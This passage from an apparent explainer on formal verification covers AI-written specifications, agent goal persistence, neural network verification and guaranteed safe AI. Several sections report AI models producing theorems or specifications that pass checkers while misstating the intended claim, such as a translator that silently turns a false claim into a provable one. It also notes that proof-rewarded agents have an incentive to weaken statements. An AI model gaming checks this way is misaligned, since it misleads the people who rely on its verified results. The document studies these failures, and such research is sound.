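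3<sup>x</sup> = 5, so 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51

If 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>x+2</sup> is 9 times as large, so it equals 45. A faithful translation of the claim that it equals 51 would be false and unprovable. The model, Kimina, instead produced a Lean theorem in which x is a natural number. The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, so the hypothesis "3<sup>x</sup> = 5" is impossible. Any statement of the form "if A, then B" is true when A is impossible, so the theorem is provable, and it would be provable with any other number in place of 51. Contradictory assumptions about a machine's environment have the same effect on a proof about the machine.

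According to Tolmach and Klaus, Cornish and colleagues found such silent corrections in every specially trained translator they tested, and most often in those that were best at translating correct statements. Picking a translator by its score on correct mathematics may therefore favor the ones that make the most silent corrections. In software, people most need a faithful specification when their program is wrong, and a translator that silently corrects the claim would hide the fault.

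One defence is to ask for an example that satisfies the theorem's hypothesis. No natural number x satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, so the theorem fails this test. Asking for an example also helps catch requirements about states that never occur. If a water tank has a capacity of only 10 litres, the requirement "Whenever the tank contains 12 litres, the valve is closed" is true of every controller, including one that never closes the valve.

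### Specifications of existing systems

The specification in the list example differs from the intent. A formal description of an existing system can also differ from the system itself. Tolmach and Klaus report results from SysMoBench, which tests how well AI models describe real distributed systems in TLA+, a formal language for systems that do many things at once. Across leading models, the descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on conformance to the systems' code.

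One case concerned etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. The machines agree on changes using a published procedure called Raft. When Claude was asked to describe etcd's version of Raft, it returned roughly the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper. That description passed every check but had little to do with etcd. In another case, a new vote from a machine replaced its old one in the real program, but the model's description kept both. A proof about either description could be correct and still miss a bug in the code, or find one that the code doesn't have.

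Tolmach and Klaus cite two more studies. In one, an agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements in Lean. It got 89.5% of them to compile, which means they had valid syntax and consistent types, but only 60.5% of its versions were faithful to the originals. The other study examined specifications that AI models wrote in Verus, a verifier for Rust. Some omitted assumptions about the inputs, some accepted wrong outputs, and some rejected correct ones. AI judges missed a quarter of these failures.

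Similar mistakes have appeared in published work. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, some with machine-checked files. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 such files, or 13%, did not state the theorem their paper claimed. The proofs in those files could all still be correct, because the checker only compared each proof with the statement it was given.

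These percentages don't combine into one rate, because the studies count different things and most of them set tasks without human review. Nobody seems to have measured the rate for specifications that experts write or review carefully, such as those for seL4 or Signal. But the studies do show that when the same model writes the statement and the proof, a checker's acceptance is weak evidence that the statement is faithful. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement to make the proof easier.

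### Remedies and their gaps

The stricter evaluation in Vempaty and colleagues' study uses Post2Exe, a method its inventors published earlier in 2026. It turns a postcondition into a small program and runs that program on outputs known to be right or wrong. For the list 5, 3, 7, the postcondition "result ≥ 0" accepts the wrong output 0, which shows that it is too weak. The method depends on which wrong outputs people try. If they try only 0 and 5, then "at least as large as every number in the list" rejects both and looks sound, although it would accept 15. The method also needs a finished output, so it can't test a liveness property.

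DeepMind's team did something comparable with a whole program. EconoTimes reports that they put two old bugs back into test versions of the Signal code, and machine-checked proofs showed that each bug broke one of the security theorems. A specification that rules out known mistakes does constrain the program, but it remains uncertain whether it also rules out mistakes that nobody has made yet.

Human review can catch omissions that no test was designed to find, and people have more time for it when proofs take little effort. The processor team reviewed roughly 500 lines of definitions by hand. For Signal, the statements and definitions that people have to trust total about 26,000 lines, including a formal description of the processor's instructions. That is a small fraction of the millions of lines of proof, but it is as long as several books and written in a notation few people read fluently.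 Reviewers may also share the blind spot of whoever wrote the specification, so a team of plumbers could approve every line of the water tank's specification without thinking of bacteria.

Another approach is to reduce what people need to trust. Unlike a proof about source code, a proof about the compiled program doesn't rely on a formal model of the programming language or on a correct compiler, which is why both Anthropic and DeepMind worked on compiled code. Leip (2026) makes the same case for a proof on x86, the type of processor in most servers, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. People still need to check the formal models of the processor and the operating system, as well as the software that runs a verified program. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified version of the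 compression library zlib and finding a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the code that Lean programs need to run. Reducing what people need to trust also doesn't fix a specification that describes the wrong behaviour.

Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code into a formal description by fixed rules, so that the description keeps matching the code. Engineers define what each construct of the programming language means, prove that the rule for translating it preserves that meaning, and extend the result to whole programs by induction on program structure. CompCert's developers proved their compiler correct this way. Engineers can correct a faulty rule once for every program, whereas an AI model's translation can go wrong differently each time. An easier check is to run the program and its formal description on the same inputs and compare the results. A faithful translation of a program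 with a bug contains the bug, and someone still has to state what the program should have done.

Sometimes a specification can be based on an existing test, standard or program. Anthropic's no-crash properties came from tests that the libraries' developers had written. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib meets RFC 1950, the public standard for its data format. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool for translating Rocq programs into Lean. The tool derives the specification from the original program, so a translation is correct if it provably means the same as the original. With this approach the model doesn't have to invent a specification, but any mistakes in the old test, standard or program carry over into the new specification. The approach also doesn't help with a program that does something new.

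### What should "verified" mean?

Keles, a researcher on software testing and verification, argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that people should stop using the phrase "formally verified software". He thinks the accurate phrase is "formally verifying X properties of Y", with a list of what the proof takes on trust. For example, Category Labs proved that, in a particular blockchain design, any transaction the network accepts will be able to pay at least its fees when the network executes it. A reader can tell from that statement that the proof covers only that property.

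Keles thinks the loose phrase "formally verified" did less harm when verification was rare. Readers could assume that the CompCert and seL4 teams had not proved something trivial, because the teams' reputations were at stake, other experts reviewed the work, and later projects built on it. He guesses that with AI, the amount of software described as formally verified has grown perhaps a thousandfold, far beyond what such informal scrutiny can handle.

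A dispute earlier in 2026 shows what can happen when the label "verified" suggests more than the theorem proves. Symbolic Software (2026) published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company known for verified code, along with a paper on what it saw as the pattern behind them. Replying for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) wrote that the company always tells its users what it verifies, against which specifications and under which assumptions. He also said it was revising its documentation to make this clearer. The two sides disagreed about a good deal, but both accepted that "verified" code can have bugs that the proofs don't cover. Some projects now publish the list that Keles asks for. The Ethereum Foundation, for instance, includes the theorem statements among the things that readers of one of its proofs have to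 trust.

Writing specifications still finds real bugs, even when the specifications are imperfect. Boris Cherny, who leads the development of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise one of the company's software packages, and Tolmach and Klaus report that a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. OpenNET reports that Claude's work on the 123 libraries turned up hundreds of errors that fuzz testing had missed. Specifications can also expose bugs without a proof. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent guess properties that a program ought to have and then search for inputs that break them. The agent found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three widely used packages for scientific computing.

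Both views can be right because a wrong specification is easier to detect from a bug report than from a proof. If a doubtful specification leads to a suspected bug, a developer can check it by running the program on the offending input. If the specification was wrong, the developer has lost an hour. A proof that no input causes trouble gives the developer no such input to test, so a mistake in its specification can go unnoticed until it harms someone. Tolmach and Klaus, who welcome Cherny's result, make the same distinction. They say his method is very effective at finding bugs but does not yet show whether the code is correct.

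For some software, it may be impossible to specify completely what people want. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can say precisely what an engine should do, but whether a seat is good depends on the taste, habits and body shape of the person in it. He thinks people can still prove particular facts about such software, but that looking for a single formal definition of its correctness is hopeless.

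## What does it mean for an agent to keep its goal?

People who say that a system keeps pursuing its goal may be making any of three claims:

- Outcome: the thing people wanted happens.
- Behaviour: on every trace the system can produce, its actions satisfy a specification.
- Aim: something inside the system represents the goal and guides its choices.

The water tank example shows that each of the three can be true while the other two are false. The outcome is a water level between 5 and 9 litres, and the specification of behaviour is the valve rule (open at 7 litres or less).

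Suppose the controller has stopped working with the valve shut and 8 litres in the tank, and the whole town is away for a week. The level stays at 8, which is the right outcome. But the controller has no goal, and it would break the valve rule as soon as the level fell to 7.

When the sensor is stuck, the controller follows the valve rule on every trace, and the tank still overflows. The controller has no aim in this case either, since its program contains only the number 7 and not the range it is supposed to protect.

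Suppose a controller has only the aim. It stores the range as data, predicts the effect of opening or closing the valve, and picks whichever keeps the tank fullest without leaving the range. But its prediction formula mistakenly assumes that the valve adds 1 litre instead of 2. At 8 litres it opens the valve, predicting a level of 9 at most, and the level can reach 10. The range guided the controller's choice, but the controller broke the rule and missed the outcome.

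An agent, in this field, is a program that chooses its own actions in some environment. Ordinary temporal logic can express claims about outcomes and behaviour, but claims about an agent's aims need a language that can also describe what the agent believes and wants. Researchers developed such languages around 1990.

### Persistent goals

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions are more than strong desires, because a person who intends something is committed to a partial plan for doing it. *Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) made this idea of commitment precise by stating when an agent can drop a goal. Its central idea is the persistent goal, which an agent drops only when it believes that it has achieved the goal or that it never can.

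Their logic describes beliefs and goals using possible worlds, each of which is a complete sequence of events. (BEL x p) means that p is true in every world that agent x considers possible. (GOAL x p) means that p is true in every world compatible with what x has chosen, and x can choose only among worlds it considers possible. (LATER p) means that p is false now and will eventually be true. (BEFORE a b) means that b never becomes true unless a has become true by then. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restates the definition. With W as shorthand for (GOAL x (LATER p)), it is:

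(P-GOAL x p) ≡ (BEL x ¬p) ∧ W ∧ (BEFORE ((BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p)) ¬W)

An agent x that keeps a goal p believes that p isn't true yet, wants p to become true, and won't stop wanting this until x believes either that p is true or that p will always be false.

All three conditions concern what x believes and chooses, and none requires x to do anything about p. Cohen and Levesque nevertheless proved that p eventually happens if x has p as a persistent goal, is right whenever it believes p, and never concludes that p is impossible before dropping the goal. The proof also assumes that no agent pursues a goal forever. Since x must drop the goal at some point, it must first believe that p is true or impossible. It doesn't conclude that p is impossible before dropping the goal, so it must believe that p is true. Because x is right whenever it believes p, p happens.

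The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected, in an example Creel quotes, that he could have the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, should stand on top of Mount Everest. As long as Singh never gives up hope and would recognise success, the theorem implies that Kohl will reach the summit, even if neither of them does anything to bring it about. Creel's version of the theory replaces the assumption that nobody persists forever with narrower ones. Singh's example also matters for verification because it shows that an agent can keep a goal without working towards it.

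### Three kinds of commitment

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat beliefs, desires and intentions as separate, and goals as the desires an agent has chosen to pursue. In their logic, time branches into different futures depending on what the agent does. "Inevitable" means true in all futures from a given point, and "optional" means true in at least one.

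Let I stand for INTEND(inevitable ◇φ), the intention that φ should inevitably come about at some point. "I U P" means that I lasts until P becomes true, or forever if P never does. The three kinds of commitment are then:

- Blind: I → inevitable (I U BEL(φ))
- Single-minded: I → inevitable (I U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ)))
- Open-minded: I → inevitable (I U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ)))

A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent may also give up when it no longer believes that success is possible. A persistent goal is slightly stricter, because the agent must believe that success is impossible before giving up. An open-minded agent may give up once the intended outcome is no longer among its goals.

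Rao and Georgeff also assume that every intention ends eventually, so a blindly committed agent always comes to believe that it has succeeded. If its beliefs are true, it has succeeded, but if φ is unachievable, the same axioms imply that the agent will falsely believe it has achieved φ. Rao and Georgeff concede that such theorems are less useful than one would like, partly because the proofs never use the axiom that agents act on their intentions. They then prove a result for single-minded agents that take only intended actions and keep their relevant beliefs while doing so.

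Open-minded commitment only weakly guarantees that an agent will keep its goals. The formula ties the agent's intentions to its goals but doesn't limit when or why the goals may change, so an agent whose goals drifted every week could satisfy it.

### Checking programs that store their goals

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) program stores these attitudes as data. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, by de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, introduced the programming language GOAL, which gives each agent a belief base and a goal base, both containing logical sentences. No sentence in the goal base may follow from the belief base, so an agent can't have a goal that it believes it has already achieved. Blind commitment is the default in GOAL, according to *The Home of the GOAL and MARBEL Agent Programming Languages*. Hindriks and van der Hoek later showed that GOAL programs fit Cohen and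 Levesque's logic, so people can use part of that logic to prove properties of the programs.

Model checkers can do this work too. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, used one called AJPF, which runs the agent's program on a special virtual machine that can go back and try every alternative. Its formulas combine temporal operators with statements about the agent's data:

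- B f is true if f follows from the agent's beliefs.
- G f is true if f is in the agent's set of goals.
- I f is true if f is a goal and the agent has selected a plan to achieve it.

The checker tests whether the agent still has a goal by looking for that goal in the program's memory at every state the program can reach.

One of their test cases was a robot that searches a collapsed building, represented as a grid of nine squares, for a trapped person. The checker didn't simulate the building. Each time the robot consulted its sensors, the checker tried both possible answers, "person here" and "no person here". It verified this property automatically:

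always (if B can_leave, then B found or B area_empty)

In other words, the robot never believes that it can leave unless it believes that it has found the person or that the area is empty. Dennis and colleagues also verified that if a second robot, which lifts rubble, believes the person is in a certain square, it eventually either intends to free the person or believes the person is free. They couldn't prove that this robot eventually believes the person is free, because its sensors might never report that the rubble is gone.

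AJPF checks an agent's actual code before the agent runs, so the check doesn't slow the agent down. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives this as a reason to use BDI agents for a robot's high-level decisions. The check is typically much slower than ordinary model checking, which works on a simplified formal model.

Dennis and colleagues state that their guarantees cover an agent's decisions, not the effects of those decisions on the world. They replace "nothing bad ever happens" with "the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening". They argue that this is the right requirement for a decision-maker, and that it avoids hiding assumptions about the world in a simulation, where users may never see them.

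### A goal dropped by mistake

Take a smaller search with three squares and a robot whose stored goal is "found". Its commitment rule is single-minded, and an engineer could write it for a checker like AJPF:

always (if G found, then G found until B found or B area_empty)

The person is in square 2, but dust covers the sensor while the robot is there.

| Robot's position | Sensor reading | Squares the robot believes empty | Is "found" still a goal? |
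|---|---|---|---|
| Square 1 | No person | 1 | Yes |
| Square 2 | No person (wrong) | 1 and 2 | Yes |
| Square 3 | No person | 1, 2 and 3 | No |

After square 3, the robot believes that there is nobody to find, so it drops the goal and leaves. It has followed its commitment rule at every step, but the person is still under the rubble. The checker would have accepted this trace, because it allows any sensor reading and checks only whether the robot responds properly to its beliefs.

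A blindly committed robot would have searched the building again and might have found the person after the dust had settled, but it would also never stop searching a building with no one in it.

Dennis and colleagues add assumptions about the environment to the property they have checked, so that they can draw conclusions about an actual rescue and not only the robot's decisions. If the sensors and motors always work and the person stays in one square, the robot eventually finds the person. Accurate sensors alone aren't enough. If the person crawls from square 3 to square 1 after the robot has searched square 1, the robot wrongly believes that square 1 is empty, even though every sensor reading was correct.

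Communication offers some protection. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) describes two drivers, one leading the other home. If the leader had only an individual commitment, he could speed off once he realised he didn't know the way, leaving the other driver puzzled. Under the paper's definition of a joint commitment, an agent that privately concludes that the goal is achieved or impossible acquires a new goal of letting its partner know. A rescue robot with such a commitment would report "area empty" before leaving, and someone who could hear knocking from square 2 could send it back.

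### When the goal should change

An agent should sometimes drop a goal that it could still achieve. In *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge describe a robot going to the fridge because its owner asked for a beer. If the owner no longer wants the beer, the robot should stop, but a blindly committed robot would fetch it anyway.

Levesque and colleagues handle such cases by giving the persistent goal a condition q, which stands for the agent's reason for having the goal. The agent may then also drop the goal if it believes q is false. For the robot, q is "my owner wants a beer". Hübner and colleagues implement this by adding one rule to the agent's program that drops the goal when the agent no longer has that belief. They do the same for a museum robot, which stops cleaning at nightfall or when it believes the waste is gone.

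Their rule makes the robot drop the goal, while the definition only permits it to. A robot that knew its owner had changed his mind and fetched the beer regardless would still satisfy the definition. An engineer who wants the robot to accept an authorised correction therefore has to verify two properties:

always (if G beer, then G beer until B done or B impossible or B withdrawn)

always (if B withdrawn, then eventually not G beer)

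The first rule stops the robot from losing its goal for any reason other than a cancellation, but a robot that ignores every cancellation satisfies it. The second excludes that robot by requiring a response to a cancellation, though on its own it would allow a robot that drops every goal immediately. Both rules also depend on what counts as "withdrawn". If a guest can imitate the owner's voice, the robot may give up a goal that its owner still has, and the proof will not prevent this. Whether an agent that could rewrite its own goals would keep such a rule is a separate question.

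### Systems without a readable goal

Engineers can verify goal persistence directly in a BDI program because the goal is an entry in memory and the program's rules determine how that entry affects its choices. A learned system usually has no such entry. For example, engineers cannot look up "G level between 5 and 9" in the trained tank controller.

Storing the goal as text does not make agents built on language models an exception. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) maps the BDI categories onto these agents, with memory as beliefs, goals and constraints as desires, and active plans and calls to software tools as intentions. Engineers can prove that the surrounding program never alters the stored goal, but that text is only an input to the language model, and nobody wrote the rules by which it affects the model's output. The proof would therefore cover only the agent's memory,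 and the model might act on something else.

One option is to verify an agent's behaviour without considering its aim. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of research on specifying and verifying such agents, describes formal models that treat the language model as a non-deterministic oracle, a component whose answers the checker can't predict. If the checker covers every answer the formal model allows, the proof doesn't depend on why the language model gives any of them, just as the proof about the tank doesn't depend on why people draw water.

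The other option is to find the aim first, by searching inside the trained model for whatever guides its choices, and then check whether the aim persists. This is harder, but knowing the aim could help people predict what the system will do in situations their specification doesn't cover.

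## Can a trained neural network be proved to meet a specification?

Once training stops, a neural network is a fixed mathematical function, so people can prove theorems about it as they do about a program. The network takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness values in an image, and passes them through layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple function to each sum. The most common function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Training sets the weights, also called parameters. An image classifier computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score.

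Nobody can write a formula for "a picture of a stop sign", so researchers often prove a property that doesn't need one. They call it local robustness. For a network f, an image x and a small number ε, it is:

for every x′ with |x′<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>i</sub>| ≤ ε at every position i: label(f(x′)) = label(f(x))

In other words, the label stays the same as long as no number in the image changes by more than ε. One standard test uses images of 3,072 numbers and sets ε to 1/255, a single step of brightness. Each number can go up a step, go down a step or stay the same, so there are 3<sup>3072</sup> possible images, a figure with 1,466 digits. A proof covers all of these images, which are too many to test one by one.

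The formula compares the network's answers only with each other, so a network that labels everything "cat" counts as perfectly robust. The formula also covers only inputs close to x. It would not cover another photograph of the same stop sign taken a minute later, because the two photographs would differ by far more than one step of brightness.

### Bounding and splitting

The simplest way to prove such a property is interval bound propagation. The verifier replaces each input with a range and works out the range of each number the network computes. If x is between 0 and 1, for example, then 2x + 1 is between 1 and 3. This eventually gives a range of possible scores for each label. If the lowest possible score for one label is above the highest possible score for every other label, the network's label can't change while the inputs stay within their ranges.

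The ranges include every value the network can produce, so this method never proves anything false. But they may also include values the network can't produce. Take this expression, for x between 0 and 1:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), where ReLU(x) can range from 0 to 1. The output is always 0, but interval bound propagation bounds each term separately, without tracking that both depend on the same x. It therefore computes a lowest output of 0 − 1 = −1 and a highest of 1 − 0 = 1, so it can't prove that the output is below 0.5.

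Branch-and-bound deals with this by splitting the problem and bounding each part. Splitting the interval from 0 to 1 in half narrows the range to between −0.5 and 0.5 on each half, and splitting it into ten pieces narrows the range to between −0.1 and 0.1 on each piece. This takes little computation for one input, but cutting each of 3,072 inputs into ten pieces would produce 10<sup>3072</sup> boxes.

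Better verifiers track how each number depends on the input. Some use a zonotope, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines as a centre plus a list of directions, each of which can be scaled by any number between −1 and 1. In the example, x is 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is between −1 and 1. Since x is never negative, ReLU doesn't change it, and (0.5 + 0.5e) − (0.5 + 0.5e) is exactly 0.

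The imprecision returns if x can be negative. Suppose x is between −1 and 1, and two separate neurons both compute ReLU(x). ReLU bends at 0, so no single straight line describes it, but a verifier can enclose it between the lines x/2 and x/2 + 1/2. If the verifier lets each neuron's output be anywhere in that band, independently of the other, the difference between the outputs appears to be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5. The verifier can fix this by handling each side of the bend separately. Both outputs equal x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so their difference is always 0. However, a network with n such bends may need up to 2<sup>n</sup> cases, and large networks have millions of neurons.

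### The 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of a yearly competition between verifiers. For each problem, a verifier is given a network, a property and a time limit, and must either prove the property or find an input that violates it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The developers of the second-place verifier built it in two months with the programming tool Claude Code. A deliberately basic verifier, entered as a baseline, solved 46%.

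The networks varied widely in size and purpose:

| Test set | Parameters | Inputs | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | A flying drone's controller is stable |
| cersyve | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | A control system stays within safe limits |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | Rewordings of a sentence stay in the same class |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions obeys ten rules |
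| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | An image's label is locally robust |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | An image keeps its label when one or more pixels change slightly |

The 94% is a share of problems chosen for a contest, so it doesn't mean that verifiers can prove 94% of what engineers want to know. The vision transformer test set excluded images that were easy to verify and images with known counterexamples. VGG-16, the largest network, accounted for only 18 problems, some of which allowed just one pixel to change.

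Certified accuracy is more informative. It is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness. One network trained to be easy to verify labelled 83.5% of small photographs correctly, and its certified accuracy was 66.0% when each number in the image could change by up to 2/255. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

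Some of the difficulty is unavoidable. One test set in the competition consists of 3-SAT logic puzzles translated into networks. Each network can produce a certain output if and only if its puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

Verifiers can also be wrong. The fourth-placed one gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. A proof assistant produces a proof that a small checker can confirm, but most verifiers report that a property holds without producing one. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. They also note that many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, although computers round results. Rounding can change the network's answer near the boundary between two labels, so a property proved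 for the formal model may not hold for the network as it runs.

### Controllers that act repeatedly

A goal that must hold over time applies to a network that acts repeatedly. In closed-loop verification, engineers combine the network with a formal model of its environment and prove that a property holds in every possible run of the combined system.

Take a trained controller for the water tank, which reads the level and opens the valve if the network's output is above 0. The level can now be any number, not just a whole one, but the other assumptions stay the same. The level stays between 5 and 9 litres if a verifier can prove two facts about the network:

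- For every level from 5 to 6, the output is above 0.
- For every level from 7 to 9, the output is 0 or below.

The open valve takes a level between 5 and 6 to a level between 6 and 8. The closed valve takes a level between 7 and 9 to a level between 6 and 9. If the level is between 6 and 7, the network may open or close the valve, because the next level is between 7 and 9 with the valve open and between 5 and 7 with it closed. The next level is between 5 and 9 in every case, so by induction the level stays in that range at every future step. The engineers can prove this without knowing why the network opens the valve when it does.

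For most systems, nobody knows in advance which set of states to use in the induction. One option is to compute forwards from a set of possible states, repeatedly bounding the network's actions and the states those actions lead to. Each step's bounds are a little too wide, and the excess builds up, so this works best over short periods. Another option is to train a second network to mark which states are safe. In the cersyve problems, the verifier has to prove that every marked state is within the limits and that no step leads from a marked state to an unmarked one. The marked set is then an invariant, even though training found it by trial and error. In the drone problems, a network assigns each state a number that should keep falling as the drone approaches its target, much like a ranking function.

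These proofs still depend on assumptions about the environment. The formal model of the drone's flight is itself a small neural network that researchers trained to imitate the physics, so the stability proof applies only to that imitation. Camera images add a difficulty, because it is hard to specify which images a controller might receive. In another test set, a controller uses camera images to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. Its designers attached a second network that generates each image from the plane's position, its heading and two numbers that stand for other variations in the scene, so a verifier has to handle four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The proof then rests on the precise assumption that every real image matches one the generator can produce. This may still be false, for instance if rain falls on the lens. Engineers can also leave a controller unverified and put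 a shield around it.

### Language models

The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters, about as many as VGG-16. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion, nearly 3,000 times as many as VGG-16 and over 5 million times as many as the vision transformers in the competition. These language models are also transformers, which are harder to bound than VGG-16 because they include more kinds of curved functions.

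Language models are also hard to verify because they have so many possible inputs. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> prompts of 20 tokens. In the worst case, a verifier that could only run the model and look at its answers would have to try every prompt. The paper therefore argues for proving properties of structured sets of inputs, such as all the sentences that follow a simple pattern.

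So far, researchers have verified parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives certified bounds for GPT-2's first two attention layers, which move information between tokens, on a handful of sample texts.

Understanding how a network works can make proofs about it shorter. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on very small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. The obvious way to prove such a network's accuracy is to run it on every list. With 64 possible numbers, there are about 17 million lists of length four and over 10<sup>18</sup> of length ten.

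Suppose researchers find that the network pays more attention to larger numbers and copies whichever number gets the most. A proof can then check pairs of numbers, of which there are only 4,096, and combine the results. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a program uses the network's weights and a proposed explanation to compute a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A poor explanation leads to a low bound or a long computation, so the method also tests the explanation.

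Gross and colleagues proved claims about the accuracy of small neural networks, using varying amounts of understanding of how the networks work. Running a network on every possible list gives its exact accuracy. Their shorter proofs gave guaranteed lower bounds on accuracy, which were tighter when the explanation matched the network more faithfully. They call their evidence preliminary. The networks had a single layer and lacked some standard components, and the researchers could not shorten the part of the proof about copying by much.

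The main obstacle for Gross and colleagues was what they call compounding structureless errors. An explanation never accounts for everything in the weights, and the remainder has no pattern that a proof could use. The proof therefore has to assume the worst about each leftover error. If there are 100 errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01, they could add up to 1, though with random signs the total would typically be about 0.1 in size. Intervals fail on ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for a similar reason, since they combine the worst cases for the two terms, which never occur together. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might settle for guarantees about typical cases.

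Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied verification to explanations of real language models. To interpret a model, researchers often train a second network that imitates one of its layers using features people can label, such as "pathogen". Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to bound the difference between the two networks when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. For GPT-2, they could prove such bounds one layer at a time, but the later layers matched less well, and attacks confirmed that the mismatch was real. Retraining the imitation with verification in mind cut the proved bound by about 90% in the layer they report. Even so, they could prove for only two or three of a sentence's 20 most active features that synonyms would not push them out of the top 20. Part of the cause is GPT-2 itself, whose next-word prediction changed in 21%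 of cases when a single word was replaced with a synonym. They say verifiers do not yet scale to the full model.

This work matters to anyone who hopes to find a system's aim in its weights and check that it persists, because a feature's label is weak evidence about an aim if replacing a word with a synonym can switch the feature off.

### What would the specification be?

Even a verifier that could handle the largest language model would need a formal specification to check the model against. People ask these models to be helpful and to avoid harm, but nobody has formally specified either. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the world, such as whether the person who asks about aspirin is allergic to it. Engineers could instead require that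 the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A simpler, easily measured substitute may track harm well in ordinary cases but stop doing so once a system optimises for it.

The safeNLP problems show what people can specify at present. One of the two networks recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. Its developers took such questions, generated rewordings, converted them all to lists of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contains each question and its rewordings. The verifier must prove that the network recognises every point in a box as such a question. The proof does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box or the chatbot's reply.

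Dalrymple and colleagues propose a general approach to AI safety that they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, including what its authors are unsure about.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

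In Zave and Jackson's formula, the world model is K and the safety specification is R. Dalrymple and colleagues let the verifier check each output before anyone acts on it, instead of requiring a proof about the network's weights. A large, unreadable AI model could then propose a plan for running a power grid, and only a plan proved to meet the specification would go ahead. This avoids the difficulty of proving things about a large network, but the guarantee depends more on the world model and the specification.

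They grade each part by how much safety it would provide. World models range from none, through simulators that nobody can inspect, to models that provably follow from the laws of physics. Specifications range from none to one that covers everything people might want in every context. Verifiers range from no guarantee, through tests, to proofs short enough for people to read. They think a strong guarantee requires at least a known limit on how much the verifier has left unchecked.

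Their framework also allows for errors in the world model. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps has at least a (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> probability of being safe in reality. This guarantee weakens as plans get longer. For an ε of 0.1%, the bound is about 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors, made bolder claims in a 2023 paper whose subtitle calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most tasks.) As Dalrymple and colleagues summarise it, the plan builds on hardware with physics-based proofs that it meets its specification and reveals tampering. Larger systems would combine such parts and their proofs. Where possible, ordinary verified programs would replace neural networks,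 perhaps after AI tools had extracted the algorithms the networks had learned. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples include DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson has argued that such guarantees will not be available in the near term for the most important threats. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, replied to him and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

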